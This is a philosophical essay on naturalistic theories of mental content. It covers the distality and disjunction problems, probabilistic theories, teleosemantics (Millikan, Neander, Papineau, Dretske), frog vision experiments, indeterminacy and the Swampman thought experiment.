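When a woman sees a horse in daylight, light from the horse produces a pattern on her retina, which leads to the thought HORSE. The distality problem is to explain why HORSE represents the horse rather than the light, the retinal pattern or the nerve signals in between.

Suppose that horses always produce the same retinal pattern. If the pattern stopped causing HORSE, horses would stop causing HORSE too. But if horses came to look different, the old pattern would still cause HORSE whenever it occurred. The causal link from horses to HORSE therefore depends on the link from the pattern to HORSE, but not the reverse, so Fodor's asymmetric dependence conditions imply that HORSE means the pattern.

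Fodor replied that no single pattern plays this role. A person might think of a horse because she hears a neigh, finds a hoofprint or smells a stable, and with the right background beliefs almost any stimulus could prompt the same thought. He held that a simple concept can't have an endless list of alternatives as its content. This reasonably answers the claim that HORSE means a retinal pattern, but it doesn't show that HORSE means *horse*. If horses lost their usual appearance, sound and smell, the old patterns would still cause HORSE. The second condition requires the links between those patterns and HORSE to depend on the link between horses and HORSE. They don't, so the theory may give HORSE no content.

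Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, ask whether any theory could solve both problems by using only the probabilities that connect a state with its possible causes. One natural proposal is that HORSE represents whatever makes HORSE most probable. Suppose a person sees 100 horses and 50 cows at night, and has HORSE in response to 95 of the horses and 5 of the cows:

- P(HORSE | horse) = 95/100 = 0.95
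- P(HORSE | cow at night) = 5/50 = 0.1
- P(HORSE | horse or cow at night) = 100/150 ≈ 0.67

The proposal correctly selects *horse*, because adding the cows lowers the probability. But suppose that a horse produces a certain retinal pattern 96% of the time, and that the pattern produces HORSE 99% of the time, whatever produced the pattern. If HORSE never occurs without the pattern, the probability of HORSE is 0.96 × 0.99, or about 0.95, given a horse. It is 0.99 given the pattern, so the proposal selects the pattern instead.

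Changing these numbers won't help. If horses affect HORSE only through the pattern, the probability of HORSE given a horse is an average of its probability when the pattern is present and its lower probability when the pattern is absent. As long as horses sometimes fail to produce the pattern, this average is lower than the probability of HORSE given the pattern.

We could instead say that HORSE represents whatever is most probable given HORSE. HORSE can then represent horses rather than a retinal pattern, since horses may cause HORSE through many patterns. But this brings back the disjunction problem, because *horse or cow at night* is more probable given HORSE than *horse* is.

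Roche and Sober examine eight such theories, two of which are equivalent. In the table, "yes" means the theory selects the right content for at least one possible set of probabilities.

| HORSE represents whatever... | Disjunction problem | Distality problem |
|---|---|---|
| is certain given HORSE | No | No |
| makes HORSE certain | Yes | No |
| makes HORSE more probable | Yes | No |
| is most probable given HORSE | No | Yes |
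| makes HORSE most probable | Yes | No |
| gains the most probability from HORSE | Yes | No |
| adds the most probability to HORSE | Yes | No |

They also combine these theories in 240 ways and prove that no combination can solve both problems. This is a strong result because their test is easy to pass. A theory only has to give the right answer for one possible set of probabilities, even one unlike anything in the real world.

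Roche and Sober did find one theory that passes, based on comparing how much HORSE raises the square of each condition's probability. But there is no obvious reason to square the probabilities, and the theory fails if we add that horses and cows at night each make HORSE more likely. They still think other probabilistic theories are worth exploring.

Their proof doesn't apply to theories that use something besides probabilities. In 1999, Robert Rupert proposed that a concept of a natural kind, such as HORSE or GOLD, represents the kind that is most efficient at causing it. Retinal patterns are probably not a natural kind, so his theory can exclude them. But it leaves concepts such as CHAIR unexplained, because chairs aren't a natural kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may give the wrong content even for PIG. A small child might think of a pig whenever someone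 asks which animal goes "oink, oink", but often fail to recognise a real one. If questions are also a natural kind, the theory implies that her concept represents the question, since the question causes it more efficiently than pigs do. Karen Neander answers the distality problem by asking whether the visual system has the function of responding to the object or to the retinal pattern.

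## Can biological function explain how a thought can be wrong?

A heart that stops pumping blood still has the function of pumping it, which is why we call it defective. Neander's answer to the distality problem relies on this notion of function, as do the other theories of content known as teleosemantics. These theories hold that a thought can be wrong because something can have a function without performing it. Hearts got their function from natural selection, not from anyone's intentions. If thoughts get their content in a similar way, we can explain error without appealing to what anyone means or believes.

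### What is a proper function?

In the 1970s the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if:

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

For example, animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't why animals have them, so thumping is not their function.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains what is wrong with each condition. The first rules out malfunction. If Joe's pineal gland is damaged and secretes no melatonin, secreting melatonin is not a consequence of the gland's being there, so Wright's analysis implies that this is not its function. The second condition is too permissive. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go. The current flows through him because he is holding the pole, and he is still holding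 it because the current flows. But the function of his grip is not to conduct electricity. Wright later conceded this and added the requirement that the consequence be beneficial.

Neander's 1991 definition of proper function in physiology avoids both problems. A part's proper function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and that caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part. Joe's gland has the function of secreting melatonin, even though it can't secrete any, because his ancestors' glands did and this helped them pass on their genes.

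Many philosophers refine the definition to count only recent selection, because otherwise flying would be a function of penguins' flippers, which descend from wings that helped their ancestors to fly. The definition may also be circular. If Joe's gland is a pineal gland because of its function, we can't discover its function by asking what other pineal glands did. Neander and Alex Rosenberg reply that we can trace the gland's line of descent and divide it wherever selection for a particular effect started or stopped, without first knowing the gland's function.

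On Cummins's rival account, a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the larger system. This is useful for explaining how a body works, but Joe's gland contributes no melatonin, so the account needs something more for the gland to count as malfunctioning. Some of its defenders define malfunction as being statistically unusual. But on that definition, if a disease damaged most people's glands, the damaged glands would count as normal.

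### Error without an interpreter

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, imagine someone wearing glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. She reaches to the left for things on her right. Yet her visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, since each position still produces its own state. If representing something only meant carrying information about it, we would have no reason to say she misrepresents where things are.

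Proper functions provide the missing standard:

1. Selection can give a system the function of producing a certain state only when a certain condition holds.
2. A system can have a function without performing it.
3. So the state can occur when the condition does not hold.
4. If that condition is the state's content, the state then misrepresents the world.

The engineers who built an adding machine decided what would count as a wrong answer. For an animal, its ancestors' history determines what counts as an error. This standard is purely descriptive, as a naturalistic theory requires.

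A system can fail to perform its function without being damaged. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, but most healthy sperm never do. Likewise, a healthy visual system may produce a false perception in fog.

Millikan argues in *Naturalizing Intentionality* (2000) that biological functions have a feature that many readers of Brentano thought only mental states had. The blink reflex has the purpose of keeping sand out of the eye even when sand gets in. So it can have a purpose that it never achieves, much as a thought can be about something that does not exist. Some would say that a reflex has a purpose only by analogy with things that people design. Millikan answers that this objection assumes what it is supposed to show, that only minds can give things real purposes.

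Millikan accepts that a blink is not about anything, even though it has a function and can fail to perform it. Functions can explain how something goes wrong, but we still need to know which functions make a state a representation, and what that state represents.

### Dretske's bacteria

In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Indicating is close to what he had earlier called carrying information. It still requires certainty, but it no longer depends on what the receiver already knows, since a theory of content can't presuppose knowledge. The connection does not have to be a law of nature. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor if only visitors ring doorbells in your neighbourhood. If people began making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels rang them, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor. But it would still have the function of indicating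 one, so it could be wrong.

Dretske tested this idea on certain marine bacteria that live where there is little oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field points downwards as well as north, so the magnets lead the bacteria down to the oxygen-poor mud on the sea floor. If we hold a bar magnet above the bacteria, they swim up towards the surface and die.

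This looks like a simple case of misrepresentation. But whether it is one depends on how we describe the function of the magnetosomes:

- If they have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen, they are in error.
- If they have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, they are correct, because the bar magnet really has changed it.

The history of the bacteria supports both descriptions, since the magnetosomes helped them find the mud by indicating the direction of the field. This is the distality problem again, and Dretske's first solution was to require learning. Suppose an animal recognises a predator by its shape and later learns to recognise it by its smell and call. If the animal can always learn another way, no fixed list of shapes, smells and sounds covers everything its inner state responds to, so the state must represent the predator. Barry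 Loewer objected that animals stop learning when they die, at which point the list is complete. The requirement also implies that an animal can't misperceive anything until it has learned something. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped it as a general requirement, which left the problem unsolved for innate perception.

Dretske's strict definition of indicating also makes it harder to explain how the jay learns to avoid monarch butterflies. A state of the jay's brain can get the function of indicating monarchs only if that state indicated them while the jay was learning. But if even one viceroy caused the state during that time, the state did not guarantee that a monarch was present. Fodor doubts that animals often learn in such perfect conditions.

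### What frogs and toads respond to

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts recorded the electrical activity of single fibres in the optic nerve of the frog *Rana pipiens*. They put one of the frog's eyes at the centre of a metal hemisphere 14 inches across and moved objects over its inner surface with a magnet on the outside.

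One group of fibres responded best to a small dark object moving about within the part of the visual field that each fibre covered. When the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers seven inches from the eye, these fibres did not respond. They responded strongly when an object about the size of a fly, covering one degree of the visual field, moved across the photograph. When the researchers fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the fibres again did not respond. The researchers suggested that these fibres detect bugs. But a frog will also snap at a moving pellet, and it will starve among flies that don't move.

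The German neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert began similar work on toads in the 1960s. He put a toad in a glass container, moved cardboard shapes in a circle around it, and counted how often it turned towards them each minute. The toad turned more often towards a strip moving lengthwise, as a worm does, than towards a small square. It turned much less often when the same strip stood upright as it moved. Ewert also found cells in the toad's midbrain, called T5(2) cells, that responded most to similar shapes. As Collier notes in *Seeing Past Causes*, these cells fire at anything worm-shaped, whether or not it is a worm. After damage to a nearby part of the brain, toads tried to catch almost anything that moved, including the experimenter's hand.

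These experiments show what makes the cells fire, but not whether their firing represents worms or worm-shaped things.

### Millikan and the users of a signal

Millikan, who published her theory in 1984, looks at how an animal uses a representation. She treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer, which have evolved or learned to work together. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The first beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers. To find out what the splash represents, we can take three steps:

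1. Identify what the consumers' response is for. Here, diving is for escaping danger.
2. Look at the past occasions on which the response helped to preserve this behaviour.
3. Ask what the signals had to correspond to on those occasions for the response to succeed.

Diving at a splash helped beavers only when there was danger near the splash at the time, so the splash represents danger at that place and time. Millikan calls such conditions "Normal", with a capital N because they need not be usual. A splash could represent danger even if nine out of ten were false alarms, as long as escapes on the tenth occasion explain why beavers dive. This is an advantage over Dretske's theory, because Millikan's doesn't require anything to make danger certain.

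Content also depends on a rule that connects a set of signals with a set of conditions. In a honeybee's waggle dance, the length and direction of one part correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. This rule gives content even to a dance that no bee has performed before.

For the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. The tongue mechanism's function is to feed the frog, and it has done so only when there was food in front of the frog. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan therefore holds that the signal represents frog food. Similarly, the magnetosomes in the bacteria represent the direction of oxygen-poor water, because swimming towards magnetic north has helped the bacteria only when such water lay in that direction.

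Millikan's theory seems to solve the distality problem too, because light and retinal patterns don't feed frogs. One might object that a frog can't catch a fly unless light from the fly reaches its eye. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga answers that we should take the signal as given and ask what else had to be true for the frog to get fed. Light was needed only to produce the signal, so we can exclude it. We can also exclude oxygen and gravity, which were needed but are present whether or not the signal occurs.

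Conditions that vary are harder to exclude. Neander asks what a male hoverfly represents when he chases a female. Such chases helped his ancestors pass on their genes only if the female was fertile and survived to lay eggs. Millikan's theory therefore seems to imply that he makes a mistake if he chases a female that a bat is about to eat. Millikan replies that a signal can represent only what its producer can pick up information about, and that hoverflies can't pick up information about approaching bats. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, is not convinced that her theory can exclude such conditions. When a frog sees a small dark moving thing, food is more likely to be present, and so is safe food. If this is enough for the frog's visual system to detect food, it is hard to see why it isn't enough for detecting safe food.

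### Papineau and the satisfaction of desires

Papineau, who developed his theory at the same time as Millikan, begins with desires. A desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for producing. We have desires for food, for example, because they led our ancestors to get food. Beliefs and desires cause actions together, and a belief's content is whatever has to be true for the resulting action to satisfy the desire. If you want food and a belief leads you to go to the fridge, going there will satisfy your desire only if there is food in the fridge, so that is what you believe.

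This account explains how beliefs and desires work together, but it does not always correctly identify what people desire. People want sex without wanting babies, although selection favoured the desire for sex largely because it led to babies. Wanting it to rain tomorrow has no effect on the weather, so that desire cannot have been selected for bringing rain. And a desire to dance around a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns has no history of selection.

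Papineau can reply that new desires get their content from concepts that already had a role in older desires. The dancer, for example, has used the concepts of trees and carrots before. This reply is reasonable, but Papineau then has to explain why some thoughts get their content from their parts while others, like the belief about the fridge, get it directly.

In *Teleosemantics* (2016), he also tries to avoid the overly specific contents that trouble Millikan's account by considering only what the consumer does by itself, which Neander had called its specific function. The frog's tongue mechanism catches flying insects, while other parts of the frog digest them and use the energy to reproduce. So the signal represents a flying insect, not a flying insect that will help the frog reproduce. In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (2021), Bergman asks why the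 mechanism's function isn't to catch flying insects that aren't poisonous, since the frog has no other system for avoiding poison.

### Neander and the causes of perception

Dretske's central idea is that the senses have the function of informing us about the world. A general objection is that a function is an effect that selection favoured, so it seems to concern what a representation does rather than what causes it. Neander answers that a system can have the function of responding to something. A visual system may have the function of going into a certain state when red things cause it to, because earlier visual systems that did so helped the animals that had them. On her theory, a perceptual state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state.

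A frog's eye responds to a thing's size, darkness and movement, not to how nutritious it is, and selection can't have favoured an ability that frogs never had. So on Neander's account, the signal represents a small, dark, moving thing. Such things were usually food, which explains why selection favoured the response, but she does not count being food as part of what the signal represents. The same reasoning excludes the overly specific contents, because frogs have never been able to see whether a fly is infected.

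The visual system also responds to the light that a fly reflects and to the pattern on the retina. To deal with this, Neander says that a state represents a distant thing, and not something closer in the causal chain, if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing the state in response to the distant thing; and
2. if selection also favoured producing it in response to the closer thing, this was because responding to the closer thing was a means of responding to the distant one, and not the other way round.

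A woman's visual system responds to a horse by responding to a pattern on her retina, not the other way around. So her perception represents the horse. This test of what a perception represents depends on which response is the means and which is the end, whereas the probabilities that Roche and Sober studied do not.

Several philosophers think the test fails. A critic could say that selection favoured responding to retinal patterns as a means of getting food, and that responding to these patterns usually just amounted to responding to the fly. Neander would need some independent reason to treat the response to the fly as a separate step. Justin Garson has suggested that she adopt Dretske's appeal to learning instead.

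The four theories give different accounts of the frog's mistakes.

| Theory | What the frog's signal represents | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Unsettled: the history fits a fly, food or a small dark moving thing | Unclear if the frog snaps at a pellet |
| Millikan | Frog food | Responding to a pellet, but not to an edible beetle |
| Papineau in 2016 | A flying insect | Responding to a pellet or to anything else that isn't a flying insect |
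| Neander | A small, dark, moving thing | Responding to something large, such as a hand, but not to a pellet |

Neander thinks it would be strange to say that a healthy frog makes an error when it snaps at a pellet, because its visual system is working as it should. People often make mistakes without any malfunction, but she attributes these mistakes to learning and inference, which the frog doesn't use. Healthy systems can still fail to perform their functions, as sperm usually do, and this weakens her argument. The science of vision gives her theory better support. Scientists usually explain perception by supposing that the brain first represents visible features, such as shape and movement, and only later, if at all, represents what the object is good for.

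### The kimu

Paul Pietroski invented an example in 1992 to show that Millikan's theory attributes the wrong thoughts to some animals. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation makes red things trigger a certain brain state in some of them. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. The kimu on the hill escape them, and the mutation spreads only because of this.

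On Millikan's theory, when the kimu see something red, their brain state represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction. Nothing in their brains represents red, because seeing red has helped them only by keeping them away from snorf. Yet it seems natural to say that the kimu see red and like it. Pietroski points out that we could test this by planting a red flag among a crowd of snorf, and the kimu would eagerly run towards it. They may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one standing in front of them.

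Millikan accepts that the state represents fewer snorf. She argues that what a state represents can differ from the properties that cause it, since otherwise a tortoise, which cannot see that something is nutritious, could never think that there is food ahead. Carolyn Price also defends this view, arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at something red.

Safety would be a better reason for the kimu to climb the hill, if it were their reason. But people climb hills to watch the sunrise too, and the flag suggests that the kimu are seeking red things rather than safety. Neander's theory implies that they perceive red, because selection favoured their response to red and they have never responded to snorf. But her theory avoids Millikan's problem by leaving out everything that perception can't detect directly, so she has to explain separately how any animal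 comes to represent food as food.

### Two kinds of indeterminacy

Fodor once devised a teleological theory of content, but he soon gave it up and became a leading critic of such theories. His main objection was that natural selection can't distinguish between properties that always occur together. Suppose that every small, dark, moving thing in a frog's pond is a fly, and every fly there is a small, dark, moving thing. Snapping at one is then exactly as useful as snapping at the other, so according to Fodor, the frog's signal has no definite content.

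The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Every heart that pumps also thumps, but only pumping helped animals survive, so selection favoured hearts for pumping. Fodor answers that some properties can't be distinguished even by their effects. Every triangle has three sides and three angles, but we can think of a figure as three-sided without thinking of it as three-angled. These could be two ways of thinking about a single property, or one thought could contain the concept of a side and the other the concept of an angle. Properties with different effects, such as having a heart and having a kidney, can contribute differently to a history of selection.

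This reply does not help when several properties contributed to an animal's success. Neander gives the example of an antelope gene that changes the shape of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and so increases the antelope's oxygen uptake. This lets the antelope climb to higher ground with richer pasture, so it is better fed and more likely to reproduce. Each step helped selection to favour the gene, so we can't choose between them by asking which was the cause. Similarly, the frog's signal helped it respond to small dark things, which helped it catch flies and so get food.

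Martínez shows that we can't use the amount of benefit to choose between these descriptions either. He imagines a creature with a mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby, and makes the creature eat it. Most of these things are peaches. Suppose, for example, that the mechanism switches on 100 times, and that 80 of the things are peaches. Each peach adds 5 units of fitness, and each of the other 20 things reduces fitness by 1 unit.

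| The mechanism detects... | Correct | Mistaken | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| peaches | 80 × 5 = 400 | 20 × −1 = −20 | 380 |
| orange round things | 100 × 3.8 = 380 | None | 380 |

The total is the same because both descriptions cover the same 100 meals. Calling the mechanism a peach detector rather than a detector of orange round things lowers its success rate from 100% to 80% but raises the average value of a success from 3.8 units to 5.

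Nicholas Agar suggested that the frog's signal represents all the relevant properties together, as small, dark, moving food. This gives the signal one content instead of many, but Artiga objects that the content is implausible. If it included every property that helped, the signal would also have to represent the food as not poisonous and as improving the frog's fitness.

Millikan argued in 2021 that the case for saying the frog's signal represents small dark things confuses statistical with causal explanation. Given where frogs hunt, a small dark moving thing is probably a fly, so a frog that swallows one will probably be fed. But that probability doesn't causally explain how any particular meal fed a frog. The distinction supports Millikan's view if content depends on what makes the consumer succeed. It won't persuade Neander, who thinks content depends on what causes the signal, because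 darkness and movement do cause it. In *Teleosemantics and the Frogs*, Millikan (2024) also complains that the large literature on the example has passed on a distorted picture of how teleosemantics works.

### Solving the problem or living with it

Martínez proposes that we ask why the properties on the list occur together, instead of choosing one of them. Peaches are orange, round and nutritious because of how peach trees grow, so these properties form a natural cluster. The creature's signal represents the kind of thing that has this cluster, which is a peach.

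Artiga combines a similar idea with Millikan's attention to consumers. His example is a set of dragonfly neurons that stay silent until a target about one or two degrees wide moves in a particular direction. They help the dragonfly catch its prey about 95% of the time. Suppose for simplicity that it eats only mosquitoes. The consumer, which steers the dragonfly, succeeds by reaching a mosquito rather than a pattern of light, so we can rule out the light as what the neurons represent. But the mosquito's small size, nutritional value and lack of poison also help explain this success. On Artiga's "explanation-based" theory, the neurons represent the property that explains why the others are there. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small and nutritious, whereas being small does not explain why it is nutritious or a mosquito.

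This gives a plausible answer for mosquitoes and avoids the long list of properties. The answer is less clear for an animal that eats many unrelated things, since there may be no single kind that explains why they are all nutritious. *Frogs recognize prey* (Withrington 2024) also defends a less minimal content than Neander's, using what Withrington calls a causal-behavioural theory.

Bergman thinks we should accept some indeterminacy instead. Most philosophers don't conclude that vague words such as "bald" are meaningless. He also points out that experts disagree about what a theory should say about the frog, even before they start defending their own theories. He argues that the best explanation is that the frog's signal has no single correct content.

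The disagreement could instead show that we know too little about frogs. But even if Bergman is right, the signal can still be false in some cases. If it is indeterminate whether the signal means food or a small dark moving thing, it is also indeterminate whether a pellet makes it false. A large hand still makes it false, since a hand is neither. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000), Millikan also allows that functions can be indeterminate, but says that this indeterminacy is local and usually narrow.

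The theory would be in much more trouble if human beliefs were as indeterminate as the frog's states. Bergman argues that they aren't, because we use them in inference. You can think that a pellet is small and dark but is not food, so you need one state for being small and dark and another for being food. Nothing suggests that a frog has separate states for these. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) now doubts that the frog's case is the same kind of thing as vagueness. He still thinks that a theory that assigns indeterminate contents can explain both error and why a signal makes the resulting behaviour appropriate.

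### Democracy and tomorrow

People can think about tomorrow, even though future events can't cause present thoughts. This would be a serious problem for Neander's causal theory if it applied to all concepts, but she offers it only for perception. She then needs to explain how other concepts are built from perceptual ones, which brings back the earlier difficulties with building complex concepts from simple ones. Millikan's theory handles thoughts about the future more easily because it doesn't require a thought's object to cause it. If you store food because you think it will snow tomorrow, your plan succeeds in the usual way only if it does snow.

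Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses a different problem, the common objection that teleosemantics can't explain thoughts about things that played no part in our evolution, such as democracy. Millikan answers that new things can get functions from the mechanisms that produce them. Her example is a chameleon whose skin has a mechanism for matching whatever the animal is sitting on. Real chameleons change colour mainly to signal to each other and to control their temperature, but we can suppose that such a mechanism exists. If the animal sits on a pattern that no chameleon has ever met, its new colouring has the function of matching that pattern, although selection has never favoured that colouring.

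Similarly, natural selection may have given us mechanisms for forming new concepts, so even a new concept could have a function, which is to correspond to whatever the mechanism formed it to track. But Millikan's chameleon has to match what it is sitting on, which we can see. It is much harder to say what a person's concept of democracy has to match, since she may have learned it from teachers and newspapers that used the word in different ways. Learning and cultural selection may narrow this down, because people keep using a word partly to communicate, but a theory still has to specify which uses fix the content.

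Even a new concept's function depends on the past, because the mechanism that produced the concept has a history of selection. Critics object that, on this account, an exact copy of a person formed by chance a moment ago would have no thoughts.

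## Would an exact copy of you with no history have thoughts?

Donald Davidson imagined such a copy in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, which he called Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and returns their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

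Davidson told the story to illustrate a historical theory of content, not to refute one. He believed what people mean depends partly on how they learned their words. Swampman can't recognise anyone because it has never met anyone, and it can't mean *house* by "house" because it never learned the word. Davidson could not see how it could have any thoughts. But he added in a footnote that an object created by accident could come to think. Swampman would only need time to build up a history of dealing with the things around it.

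Others had told similar stories. In 1976 Christopher Boorse imagined a population of rabbits forming by accident and argued, against Wright's theory of function, that we could still say what their organs were for. In 1984 Millikan described an accidental double of a person and, like Davidson, denied that it would have beliefs. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she explains that Davidson was concerned with the copy's lack of learning, while she was mainly concerned with its lack of ancestors.

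Critics of teleosemantics turned the story into an objection:

1. According to teleosemantics, a brain state has content only if the mechanisms that produce or use it have functions.
2. According to most versions, those functions come only from a history of selection.
3. The copy has no history of selection.
4. So at first none of its brain states has any content.
5. But the copy clearly has thoughts and perceptions.
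6. So these versions of teleosemantics are false.

If a ball flew towards the copy's head, the copy would duck just as you would. But on these theories it would not see the ball or believe that anything was coming. Millikan accepts this, and says that nothing in the copy works properly or improperly. If its brain would make good soup for cannibals, she says, making soup is as much the brain's function as thinking is.

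### Which thoughts are in dispute?

Nearly everyone agrees that an exact copy of you doesn't remember your tenth birthday, since it wasn't there. If it thinks it is going home, it is wrong, because the house is yours. And anyone who accepts the Twin Earth argument may doubt that it can think about water before it has had contact with any. None of this counts against teleosemantics in particular.

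Defenders of these theories can also accept that the copy's brain goes through the same chemical changes as yours. They can even say that it shares your narrow content, if "narrow content" means only whatever comes closest to content while depending on nothing outside the head. But they must deny that any of its states is true or false, or accurate or inaccurate, in the usual sense. If the copy looks at the bank of the swamp and walks straight to it, we would normally say that it saw where the bank was, but on these theories it was neither right nor wrong about the bank.

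### The car from the junkyard

Dretske tried to weaken the intuition in 1996 with a story described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A freak storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old Toyota Tercel, identical except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel in its "tank". We are tempted to say that the gauge is broken. Dretske answers that nobody designed it to do anything, so it isn't failing to do what it should. Neander explains the temptation by noting that in nature, anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, so we are used to inferring functions from appearances.

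Dretske is probably right about the gauge. But the copy's brain states are more like a gauge whose needle moves with the fuel. A driver could rely on that needle to decide when to refuel, even though the gauge formed by chance, and the copy's body relies on its brain states in much the same way. So the example makes it plausible that nothing in the copy can malfunction. To conclude that nothing in it has content, we also have to assume that content depends on functions of this kind, which the critics deny.

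### Is the copy like a false sample of water?

Millikan, Neander and Papineau compare the copy to XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth that looks like water but lacks its hidden chemical structure. The copy's states look like beliefs, but they aren't beliefs if the hidden nature that real beliefs share is a history of selection, which these states lack. Biologists already classify some things by their history. For example, an animal that looks just like a tiger isn't one unless it descends from tigers. *What Really Lives in the Swamp* (2025) notes that many philosophers consider a reply based on scientific kinds conclusive.

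Millikan adds that a kind is real when its members resemble one another for a reason, so that we can learn about many of them by examining a few. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and selection removes many harmful changes. You and Davidson belong to the same kind for a similar reason. Davidson and Swampman belong to a different kind, whose members share an inner structure. By examining Swampman, we could learn that Davidson speaks French with an accent, which we couldn't learn by examining you. But Millikan argues that you and Swampman share no kind narrower than *physical object*, so no science of human psychology covers you both.

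This conclusion seems too strong. If we knew that the copy's brain matched a human brain, we could use human psychology to predict which visual illusions would affect its behaviour. Millikan can reply that this prediction depends on the copy's match with one particular human, and that we can't use psychology to predict how things that form in swamps behave in general. That is true, but the thought experiment assumes that the copy matches a human.

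Peter Schulte has questioned the comparison with water in another way. Water's chemical structure explains why it behaves as it does. Water is also the liquid that covers 71% of the earth's surface, but that isn't what makes it water, because it doesn't explain water's other features. A history of selection looks more like water's covering the earth than like its chemical structure, since the copy has no such history and still behaves just as you do.

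Papineau answers that history explains why the features of representation occur together in so many animals. Sophisticated eyes have evolved separately many times. Animals with them can typically recognise a thing from different angles and learn to adjust their responses, because selection favoured animals that fitted their behaviour to their circumstances. This is a good explanation of why there are so many similar systems, but it may not explain what representation is. Selection also explains why so many animals have wings, yet a winged creature that formed by chance could still fly. Papineau needs representing to depend on history, as being a tiger does.

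### Would anyone care about the history?

In 1997 David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argued that we don't care about a belief's history in the way teleosemantics would lead us to expect. Papineau simplifies their example in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*. Surgeons replace a damaged part of a woman's brain with a silicon implant, so that she can again form certain beliefs. To block the reply that the implant gets its functions from its makers' intentions, suppose that a replica of it formed by chance in the laboratory overnight, and the surgeons used the replica by mistake. It would be absurd for the woman to complain that she still lacked the beliefs because her implant had the wrong history.

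A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked Papineau whether it would be all right to kill people like Swampman and eat them. Papineau first thought of replying that they might be conscious even without beliefs, but most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing a person usually seems worse than killing a cow because people have plans and relationships, which require states with content.

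Papineau concludes that we care about the role beliefs play, whatever fills it. A thirsty traveller on another planet would be glad to find a pool of XYZ, but this doesn't show that water isn't H2O. He argues that teleosemantics is likewise a claim about what fills the role of belief in the actual world. Imaginary copies are therefore irrelevant to the theory, though it would be false if there were many real ones.

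Papineau allowed that the copy might have beliefs, if the word "belief" applies in each imagined situation to whatever state plays the role of belief there. This makes his theory easier to accept, but it weakens the claim that our own states are beliefs because of their history. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson replied that teleosemantics then differs little from a theory on which playing that role is enough to make a state a belief. Papineau has since withdrawn the concession and now says that the copy would not represent anything.

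Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that real animals raise the same problem. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a new inner state that occurs when a snake is near and makes the animal run away. Its offspring inherit the state and respond to snakes the same way. But the state has a history of selection only in the offspring, so on these theories only they can represent snakes with it. Peters argues that every type of mental representation must have had a first owner like this.

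Defenders can't dismiss these animals as imaginary, but they can accept the result more easily than in Swampman's case. Once representation has evolved, an animal with a new kind of state may already have other states with content, so only the new one lacks it. The animal in which representation began had no other states with content, but its new state was probably very simple. It isn't very surprising if such a state becomes a representation over several generations, as a new sound might gradually become a word, but it is much more surprising that Swampman would have no states with content at all.

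### Do functions need a history?

Perhaps we could keep the connection between content and function without requiring a history. If a part's function were whatever it now contributes to survival, the copy's kidneys would have the function of cleaning its blood from the start. As with Joe's damaged pineal gland, the problem is malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if we classify kidneys by what they can now do, we include the copy's but exclude those of people on dialysis.

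Shea allows functions to come from natural selection, from learning through feedback, or from contributing to an organism's continued survival. The copy could acquire functions in the last two ways. Suppose it grabs a branch to steady itself, and this success makes it more likely to do the same again. As it keeps interacting with its surroundings, its inner states acquire content. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reports that Shea accepts that a newly formed Swampman would not have settled content immediately. Shea's account therefore agrees with Davidson's footnote, and it greatly shortens the time the copy must spend without thoughts. It doesn't remove the original objection, because the copy seems to see the branch the first time it reaches for it.

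Michael Tye proposed in 1998 that the states of a creature with no design can represent what they track when the creature is functioning well in its surroundings. Peters objects with the example of a creature that wastes energy fleeing from harmless animals. Since fleeing does it no good, its state presumably doesn't represent them. If the animals then caught a disease that was deadly to the creature, fleeing would be useful and the state would come to represent them, although nothing inside the creature had changed. Externalists might accept this change in content. But Tye also thinks that experiences are conscious because of the kind of content they have, so the creature could become conscious just because other animals fell ill.

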